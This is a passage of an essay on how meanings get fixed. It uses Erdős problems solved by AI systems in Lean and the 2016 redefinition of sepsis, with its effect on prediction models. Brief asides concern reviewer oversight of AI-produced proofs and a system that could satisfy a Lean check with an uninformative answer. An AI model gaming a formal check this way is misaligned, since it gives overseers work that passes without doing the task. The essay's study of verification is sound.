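Nine of the translation errors are slips in Lean's syntax, such as a misplaced bracket, and 103 are misunderstandings of how Lean represents things. In the other 140, the person translating got the mathematics wrong, for example by leaving out a condition stated explicitly in the English.

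Unstated conventions caused most of Aletheia's misses but only 8 per cent of these corrections. One reason is that Aletheia didn't translate anything into Lean, so it couldn't make translation errors, the most common kind among the corrections. Of the 39 corrections that don't involve translation errors, 23 (59 per cent) concern conventions. The people who wrote the Lean statements could also consult the definitions on Bloom's site, and reviewers who knew the relevant mathematics checked their work, so the writers and reviewers probably supplied many conventions before an error could occur.

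The two projects also counted different things. Feng and colleagues counted answers, so a misreading appeared in their figures only if Aletheia solved the misread problem. *Formal Conjectures* counts repairs, including repairs to statements that nobody could have proved. Neither figure gives the proportion of statements that are wrong. An audit of 100 statements from the collection comes closer, and found at least 14 to be unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

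Software can find some of these faults automatically. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and when a prover proves or disproves an open problem, a person usually finds that the statement was wrong. The maintainers also include simple test statements, and "The whole numbers have polynomial growth" would have been a good one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for contradictory assumptions, counterexamples and risky uses of subtraction or division. They ran these on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collections, and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a proof that something was wrong.

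A restricted system could run all of these checks on its own task. They would catch a statement that is false or contradicts itself, but not a definition of "even" that means "multiple of three", because a statement about multiples of three can be true and consistent.

### Problem 124: two versions of a question

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to solve Problem 124. The problem concerns numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 when written in a given base. For example, 3 is 10 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in base 7. Since 15 = 3 + 5 + 7, one can write 15 as a sum of such numbers, using each base at most once. The problem takes any bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, such that

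1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Aristotle proved that every large enough number can be written as a sum of this kind.

In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But Erdős had posed two versions of it, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

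Accounts of what was wrong with the problem differ. Feng and colleagues say that its formulation was flawed, while *Formal Conjectures* mentions an unintended extra assumption in the Lean statement, which Aristotle's proof did not need. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the page with the later Lean statements, helps reconcile these accounts. It lists the question Aristotle answered, which Erdős asked in 1997, separately from one that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked in 1996. In the 1996 version, the number taken from each base d must also be divisible by dᵏ, for a chosen k ≥ 1, and the bases must have no common factor greater than 1.

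With k = 1, every number used must end in 0 in its own base. This requirement rules out 5, which is 11 in base 4, so 15 can't be made from bases 3, 4 and 7. It also explains the condition about common factors, because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even. The 1997 version needs no such condition because 1 is available in every base. The two versions come from Erdős's own papers, whereas the extra assumption was an error in the translation into Lean.

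Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it, but called this "pure speculation". He also mentioned some weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention that the easier version has a short solution, which suggests that its authors had missed it. If they had, Erdős may have meant what he wrote, and Aristotle would then have answered his question. The kernel accepts the proof whichever version Erdős meant.

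### Problem 728: a consensus about what to ask

Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Both a and b must be larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. Read literally, the question is trivial, because a and b can both equal n. Both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large.

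Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts how people settled on a better question. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. The wording on Bloom's site was vague, and nobody was sure that Barreto's version was what Erdős had intended. Users of the site's forum discussed it and agreed to regard the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version they had identified as the real problem. It said yes, and by 6 January Aristotle had proved that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2 there are infinitely many solutions with

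εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

The upper limit on a and b excludes the trivial solution, since neither can now equal n.

The kernel accepted both proofs, but the forum decided that only the later one solved Problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the original formulation had allowed unwanted trivial solutions, and he described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. The forum's role was a little like that of the doctor who corrects Burge's patient, except that the doctor could have pointed to a dictionary, while the forum had to decide what the problem should be taken to mean.

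A system might manage without a forum by following a rule, such as discarding any reading with a trivial answer and choosing the hardest that remains. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes choosing 68 open Erdős conjectures as a test for AI systems. Where a problem allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually but not always the hardest.

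Problem 741 is a case where the rule would probably mislead. It uses the word "density", roughly the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set, found by taking the proportion among the numbers up to N and letting N grow. If the proportion settles to a single value, the set has an exact density. If it keeps rising and falling, the set still has an upper and a lower density, roughly the highest and lowest levels the proportion keeps returning to. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) presents a system that worked on Erdős problems in Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved the claim in Problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density. The claim for lower density is still open. Bloom's site nevertheless marks the problem as solved, so its status does not depend on the reading that has stayed open longest.

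### Problem 75: what Erdős wrote and what he meant

The rule about trivial readings would not have helped with Problem 75 either, because the question is substantial even as Erdős misstated it. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs. Its *chromatic number* is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points match. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the next infinity after that of the whole numbers, but whose finite parts are easy to colour. Specifically, for any ε > 0, every large enough part with n points must contain more than n¹⁻ᵋ points of which no two are joined.

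Aletheia answered that such a graph exists, using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any part with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. A part with 65,536 points therefore needs at most 7 colours, so at least one colour covers 9,363 or more points, no two of which are joined. The number of colours grows so slowly that the largest single-coloured set eventually exceeds n¹⁻ᵋ.

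The answer was correct, but outside experts told Feng and colleagues that the problem on Bloom's site was not the one Erdős had intended. Bloom had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős mistakenly left out the requirement that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. Another Google DeepMind model had solved a stronger version of the question, with some repairs by the researchers, but the graph it used has 2^ℵ₁ points, more than the missing requirement would have allowed.

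When Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction, he defers to both what the doctor says and what the doctor means, because they are the same. In Problem 75, Erdős's wording in the 1995 paper differs from what he meant, so a system that treated the paper as authoritative would solve the wrong problem. To solve the right one, it would have to defer to his intention and allow that an expert on a question can misstate it.

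Erdős could no longer correct the paper, but he had stated the problem properly in two others, one of them also from 1995. A system with all three papers and no contact with anyone could therefore have noticed that they disagreed. Comparing them would not be enough to show which was wrong, because Erdős might have dropped the requirement on purpose to ask something new. To rule that out, the system would need some idea of what he was trying to find out, which would be a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. That model would be very limited, covering only one man's interest in infinite graphs, and would be of little use for manipulating a reviewer.

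### Agreeing on the statement first

Mathematicians can also settle what a question means before anyone has an answer. The Jacobian conjecture is roughly that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its derivatives pass a certain test. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The Formal Conjectures collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, so a Lean proof of that statement's negation was enough to confirm the result.

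OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also took its Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, changing only imports, labels and notation. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem about these equations sets out four alternatives, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI proved two by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

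When a statement is written before any proof exists, its writer can't adjust it to suit the proof, and other people have time to look for mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test that formally requires statements to be fixed in advance. Bloom chose or reviewed the Lean statement of each conjecture, and a program accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to the approved version. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the test, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. If the approved statements were right, the solutions in Lean proved what was intended.

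This arrangement also gives Kumar and Garrabrant most of the independent audit they wanted. Reviewers examine a short statement that people wrote, and the kernel checks the machine's argument, so reviewers don't have to find it convincing. The advantage shrinks if AI systems write the statements too. Contributors now use AI tools for most new submissions to Formal Conjectures, and reviewers increasingly use language models to compare the Lean statements with the English ones.

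When a question asks for an answer and not just a proof, people still have some work to do even if the statement is right. Asked for the smallest number with a certain property, a system could reply "the smallest number with that property" and prove it. Lean would accept the proof, although the answer is uninformative. The maintainers also found that a careless statement can let the answer change the question. If someone writes a question in Lean about the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the kind of number, a system can answer 1, using fractions, or 0, using natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0. The maintainers now specify the kind of number before giving the system the question.

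Once someone has defined a term, its extension no longer depends on a community. A prover given a Lean definition of "prime" would keep applying the word to the same numbers even with no further outside contact. But choosing the definition does take a community, and mathematicians sometimes change it. In the nineteenth century, many counted 1 as a prime. They later excluded it, partly so that every whole number above 1 would have only one prime factorization. If 1 is a prime, 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A prover with the older definition and no outside contact could have shown that many theorems are simpler to state without 1, but it would have had no evidence that mathematicians had stopped calling 1 a prime.

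## Sepsis: a medical term that experts redefined

Mathematicians reading the old prover's theorems would only have to remember that its primes include 1, but in medicine an outdated definition can affect who gets treatment. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. From 1991, doctors officially identified it by signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. In February 2016, a group of specialists replaced those signs with signs of failing organs. If doctors had helped train a program to detect sepsis and engineers had sealed it in 2015, it would still be checking for signs of inflammation.

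### Where the labels come from

A sepsis predictor uses measurements from a patient's record, such as temperature, blood pressure and platelet count, to give a score for how likely the patient is to have sepsis or develop it soon. To train one, engineers need old records labeled by whether the patient had sepsis. No laboratory test can determine this, so they usually compute the labels from an official definition.

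*A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* describes how the algorithm's developers labelled MIMIC-III, a database of 61,532 intensive care stays. They assumed that doctors suspected an infection if a patient received antibiotics and had a culture (a sample that a laboratory checks for microbes) at about the same time. They labelled the patient septic if organ function also worsened by a set amount between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it. They then trained the program to predict these labels.

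Such a program need not contain the word "sepsis", because its labels can be a column of ones and zeros. But those labels depend partly on people, because a patient gets a 1 only if a doctor was worried enough to order a culture and antibiotics. So even a program whose only inputs are vital signs and blood results learns a little about when doctors worry.

### From inflammation to failing organs

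The 1991 definition required an infection and at least two of four signs, known together as *SIRS*, for systemic inflammatory response syndrome:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or many immature white cells

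If the patient's organs were failing too, doctors called it "severe sepsis". A second group of experts lengthened the list of signs in 2001 but kept the basic idea.

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman et al., 2016) gives the current definition of sepsis for adults, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". A task force of 19 specialists, convened by an American society and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, wrote the definition. They identify sepsis with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (*SOFA*), which gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. An infected patient whose total rises by 2 or more counts as septic.

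The task force objected that SIRS includes patients without sepsis and misses some who have it. Many hospital patients have two of the signs without ever developing an infection, and a fever may just be a healthy response to infection. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients who entered intensive care with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the signs.

For children, a SIRS-based definition from 2005 remained in use until 2024, when the Phoenix criteria replaced it. According to *Comparison of 2005 and 2024 diagnostic criteria for early identification*, a child with a suspected infection now has sepsis if they score at least 2 points for problems with the lungs, circulation, clotting or nervous system. Rodriguez and Deep (2024), in *Phoenix criteria for sepsis*, object that the main criteria leave out the kidneys and liver. An infection that damages only a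 child's kidneys may therefore not count as sepsis, although the same damage would count in an adult. ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) reports that the 2026 international treatment guidelines for children adopt a new data-driven definition.

The 2016 definition of sepsis still stands for adults, but an updated version of the score, SOFA-2, came out in October 2025. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to the records of 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infections. The two versions gave the same result for 89.6 per cent of them. Another 6.8 per cent were septic only by the new score and 3.5 per cent only by the old one, mostly because SOFA-2 assesses breathing and urine output differently. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores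 until experts agree on updated criteria for sepsis.

### Two patients

Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 78 arrive at a hospital with kidney infections. Both had healthy organs before their infections, and any measurement missing from this table is normal.

| | Woman, 30 | Man, 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.9°C | 36.8°C |
| Heart rate | 112 | 84 |
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 18 |
| White cells per mm³ | 14,000 | 9,000 |
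| **SIRS signs** | **3** | **0** |
| Platelets per mm³ | 220,000 | 95,000 (2 points) |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | 0.8 | 2.1 (2 points) |
| **Rise in SOFA** | **0** | **4** |

The woman is septic by the 1991 definition but not by Sepsis-3. She feels dreadful, but her organs are working. The man is septic only by Sepsis-3. He has no fever or racing pulse, but his kidneys are failing and he has too few platelets, which help blood clot. A program that had learned the 1991 definition perfectly would flag her but not him.

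### The same records under five definitions

The choice of definition affects thousands of patients. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied several definitions to 286,759 adult hospital stays in St. Louis between 2012 and 2018. It used the 1991 and 2016 definitions, the diagnosis codes hospitals record at discharge, and two sets of criteria from US government agencies. Medicare uses one set, SEP-1, to judge how well hospitals treat sepsis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the other, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track how common sepsis is.

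| Definition | Stays that count as sepsis | Of those, died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 definition | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| Diagnosis codes | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 22.5% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 24.1% |

The 1991 definition covers about 32,400 stays, of which about 4,400 ended in death. Sepsis-3 covers a third fewer stays (21,550) but almost as many deaths (about 4,050). Modern definitions also differ from one another. Only 7,763 stays, or 36 per cent of the Sepsis-3 group, also met the CDC's definition.

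Sepsis-3 is sometimes the broader choice. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, holds the code for a comparison that used MIMIC-III. In it, 49.1 per cent of 11,791 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital met the Sepsis-3 criteria, but only 9.0 per cent had a diagnosis code that explicitly named sepsis. Most people in intensive care have some organ trouble, so many of them will meet criteria based on it.

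### What happens to a predictor when the label changes

The best-known sepsis predictor in American hospitals belongs to Epic, which sells medical records software. Researchers usually judge predictors by their *AUROC*, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

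*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evaluations of Epic's sepsis model. In 2021 Wong and others tested the original version using a definition based on SEP-1 and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of septic patients, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Other researchers later reported AUROCs of 0.83 for the same version using diagnosis codes and 0.77 using Sepsis-3. These studies took place in different hospitals, so the definitions may explain only part of the variation.

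Dutta and colleagues avoided that difficulty by checking one set of scores against three definitions of sepsis. They used the second version of Epic's model, which each hospital system trains on its own records. Their copy was trained on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, labelled using the Sepsis-3 definition. For nearly six months in 2024, it scored every adult patient in nine hospitals in the northeastern United States every 15 minutes, and doctors did not see the scores. The study covered 198,494 visits.

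| Definition | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (training label) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model did better on SEP-1 than on the definition it was trained on. SEP-1 requires both SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, so patients who meet it are probably easier to distinguish from other patients. A predictor can evidently still rank patients well when the definition changes.

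Its alerts depend more on the definition of sepsis. With the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model flagged about 42,000 visits, and 11.4 per cent of the flags were right. If the hospitals had counted sepsis by SEP-1 instead, at most 2,366 of those flags, or 5.6 per cent, could have been right. Someone would have had to choose a new cut-off, and no one could have known that from the scores alone.

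The second version also did reasonably well in four other US health systems, where *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, though again with many false alarms. But a predictor may succeed partly by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. When other researchers counted only the original version's scores from before treatment began, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Dutta and colleagues found no such drop for Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores given after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics. Doctors who order a test for lactate, a sign of stressed tissue, often already suspect sepsis, and excluding scores given after the first such test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

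### Did the experts correct a mistake?

Singer and colleagues distinguish a *definition* of sepsis, which should describe what sepsis "is", from *clinical criteria*, which are measurable signs that help doctors find it. Organ dysfunction belongs to the definition, and a rise of 2 SOFA points is a criterion. On this view, SOFA-2 is like a better test for gold. It changes which patients doctors identify but not what they are looking for, so when the two scores disagree about a patient, one of them is wrong.

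In 2016, however, the experts also changed the definition. *Evolution of the Concept of Sepsis* treats this as correcting an error. It argues that sepsis "is, and has always been" an infection with some degree of organ dysfunction, that clinicians had always thought of it as a "bad infection", and that the 1991 conference was wrong to identify it by the ordinary signs of infection. If that is right, the woman of 30 would not have had sepsis in 2015 either, and a doctor who said she did would have been mistaken, as Archimedes would have been about his false gold.

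The older vocabulary makes it hard to accept that sepsis always involved organ dysfunction. Before 2016, doctors distinguished sepsis from severe sepsis, and Singer and colleagues list the new "sepsis" as the counterpart of the old "severe sepsis". If the term always had its new meaning, the milder kind never existed, and everyone who diagnosed it was wrong. It seems simpler to say that the experts narrowed the term from a large group of patients to a smaller, sicker group.

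A test for gold can also be checked against the metal's structure. Singer and colleagues had no definitive test for sepsis, which they call a syndrome rather than a specific illness, so they judged their criteria largely by how well these predicted death or a long stay in intensive care. Among infected patients in intensive care, SOFA predicted death with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for a rival score. The task force chose SOFA because it was simpler and better known. Its members voted on the criteria for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and 13 of 18 approved them.

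But SIRS scored only 0.64 on the same patients, and no committee vote could have changed that. The experts discovered that inflammation was a poor guide to which of these patients would die, and they decided to use "sepsis" for patients in danger of dying. The discovery did not force the decision, since they could have kept the term "severe sepsis" and told doctors to focus on that.

Some evidence still suggests that doctors use "sepsis" to refer to a condition that a definition can get wrong. *Reassessing sepsis research* questions the word "dysregulated" in the 2016 definition, because healthy people can develop sepsis and their immune systems at first respond as they should. This objection would make no sense if the definition settled what sepsis was. It resembles the doubt of Burge's character who knows what everyone says about sofas but suspects it is false.

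### Doctors who switch

If the word did change its meaning, doctors who worked through 2016 came to mean something different by it. Philosophers call this kind of change *slow switching*, after a thought experiment that Burge introduced in 1988. Richardson explains in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that a person's concepts shift to match those of a new linguistic community without the person noticing. For example, someone who moved to Twin Earth without knowing that the "water" there is XYZ might, after some years, mean XYZ by the word.

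The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* gives two interpretations of what happens to the old concept: either the new concept replaces it, or the person has both, perhaps without being able to tell them apart. Suppose a doctor who counted correctly by the 1991 definition says in 2026, "I treated fifty patients with sepsis in 2014." If her concept has been replaced, she is now saying that fifty patients had failing organs, which may be false. If she has both concepts, she may be remembering with the old one, in which case she is right.

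Unlike the traveller, real doctors could read the announcement, but switching may still be common. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports Peter Ludlow's argument that, if externalists such as Burge are right, people's thoughts may change content whenever they move between groups that use a word differently. An American doctor could move between such groups in a single day at work, by reporting cases to Medicare under SEP-1 and then recruiting for a trial under Sepsis-3.

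A sealed program can't undergo slow switching, because that requires interaction with the new community. But if a hospital kept retraining a predictor on its own records and started to label those records using the Sepsis-3 definition, the predictor's output might come to mean something new while its screen still displayed the same word.

### Birds, planes and zebras

Both answers so far assume that "sepsis" had a settled meaning in 2015. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defends *temporal externalism*, the view that what people mean by a word can depend partly on how they or others use it later. This view allows that the meaning of "sepsis" was not yet settled in 2015.

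Jackman's main example, adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson, concerns the Druids, an isolated people on an island where everything that flies is a bird and every bird flies. They call these things "aves", and nothing they have said settles whether the word means birds or flying things. Then a plane arrives. If a Druid named Edwin first sees it in the air, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has. Jackman holds that Edwin is right in both cases, so what Edwin meant all along depends on where he first saw the plane.

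Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists named a zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They eventually found that the two interbreed and shade into each other. If they had explored the region in between first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Yet people now take the name to have meant the Kenyan animal from the start.

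Jackman says that a community's beliefs about a word may conflict, and that the community can often resolve the conflict in more than one way while keeping most of those beliefs. Later use can settle what the word meant earlier only if it follows a resolution that was available at the time. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, but the change to its present use was not one of those resolutions, so people who called boys "girls" were not mistaken.

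In 2015, doctors believed that sepsis was an infection with two SIRS signs and that it was a life-threatening emergency. The woman of 30 fits the first belief much better than the second. If doctors could have given up either belief and still been talking about sepsis, the 2016 decision settled what they had meant before. But the Druids had never defined "ave", whereas the 1991 definition of sepsis was explicit and had been official for 25 years, which makes "sepsis" look rather more like "girl".

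The main objection to temporal externalism is that most people find it incredible that what someone meant in 1820 could depend on what other naturalists did in 1823. Jackman denies that this involves backward causation, since a bet made today can be "the losing bet" because of what happens tomorrow. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005), he adds that critics confuse people's general beliefs about meaning with how they interpret what others said. People may reject the theory and still interpret old remarks about Grant's zebra as he says they do.

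Medical practice gives him only mixed support. *Evolution of the Concept of Sepsis* applies the new definition to the past. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025), which reaffirms Sepsis-3, instead warns that much of its evidence comes from patients identified using outdated definitions. It treats the older studies as being about a different group of people, which is the safer way to read them.

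Jackman reports that Wilson suggested a less surprising way to handle such cases, something like *partial reference*, on which "ave" at first referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" was true, but "all aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false until the Druids had encountered and classified planes. Jackman admits he has no conclusive argument against this, but he replies that anyone who already lets past usage and other people's usage help fix meaning has little reason to exclude future usage. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defends a more limited claim, that temporal externalism can be true of some natural-kind terms.

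"Sepsis" raises a further problem for Jackman's view because the community has not settled on one use. Medicare still uses criteria based partly on SIRS, while most researchers use Sepsis-3. Jackman says when a community splits and each part develops the word differently, neither can claim to say what their predecessors meant. If this counts as a split, later usage leaves the meaning of "sepsis" in 2015 indeterminate.

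### A system sealed in 2015

Suppose the sealed program learned the 1991 definition perfectly and flags the woman of 30 in 2026. If the experts changed the word's meaning, the flag is correct in the sense the word had when the engineers sealed the program. If anyone makes a mistake, it is a doctor who takes the flag to mean that her organs are failing. Not flagging the man of 78 is correct in the same sense, but much more dangerous.

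If the experts corrected an old mistake, the flag is false, and it would have been equally false in 2015. The date the program was sealed then matters only because it came before the correction, and doesn't affect what the program's word refers to. The program could have learned on its own, from records of organ function and deaths, that infected patients with a fever and healthy organs usually recover. But to treat this as a reason to stop calling those patients septic, it would also need the information that doctors meant the word to refer to people in danger of dying.

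On temporal externalism, a meeting held after the program was sealed could make the program wrong. Jackman considers a neighbour who relies on Edwin for the meaning of "ave" and dies before any plane arrives. What Edwin says later can still settle what the neighbour meant. A program that relied on doctors until 2015 seems to be in the neighbour's position, at least for the flags it produced before then. It is harder to say whether its later flags still belong to the doctors' practice, since it keeps using the label but nothing they do affects it. On partial reference, a flag on the woman in 2015 would have been neither true nor false.

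Doctors can use the program safely without choosing between these theories. Singer and colleagues proposed numbering the definitions of 1991, 2001 and 2016 like software versions, as Sepsis-1, Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3. If the program's screen said "Sepsis-1", a doctor in 2026 would know what a flag meant and would check the patient's organs herself. She would also have to know to check the patients the program hadn't flagged.
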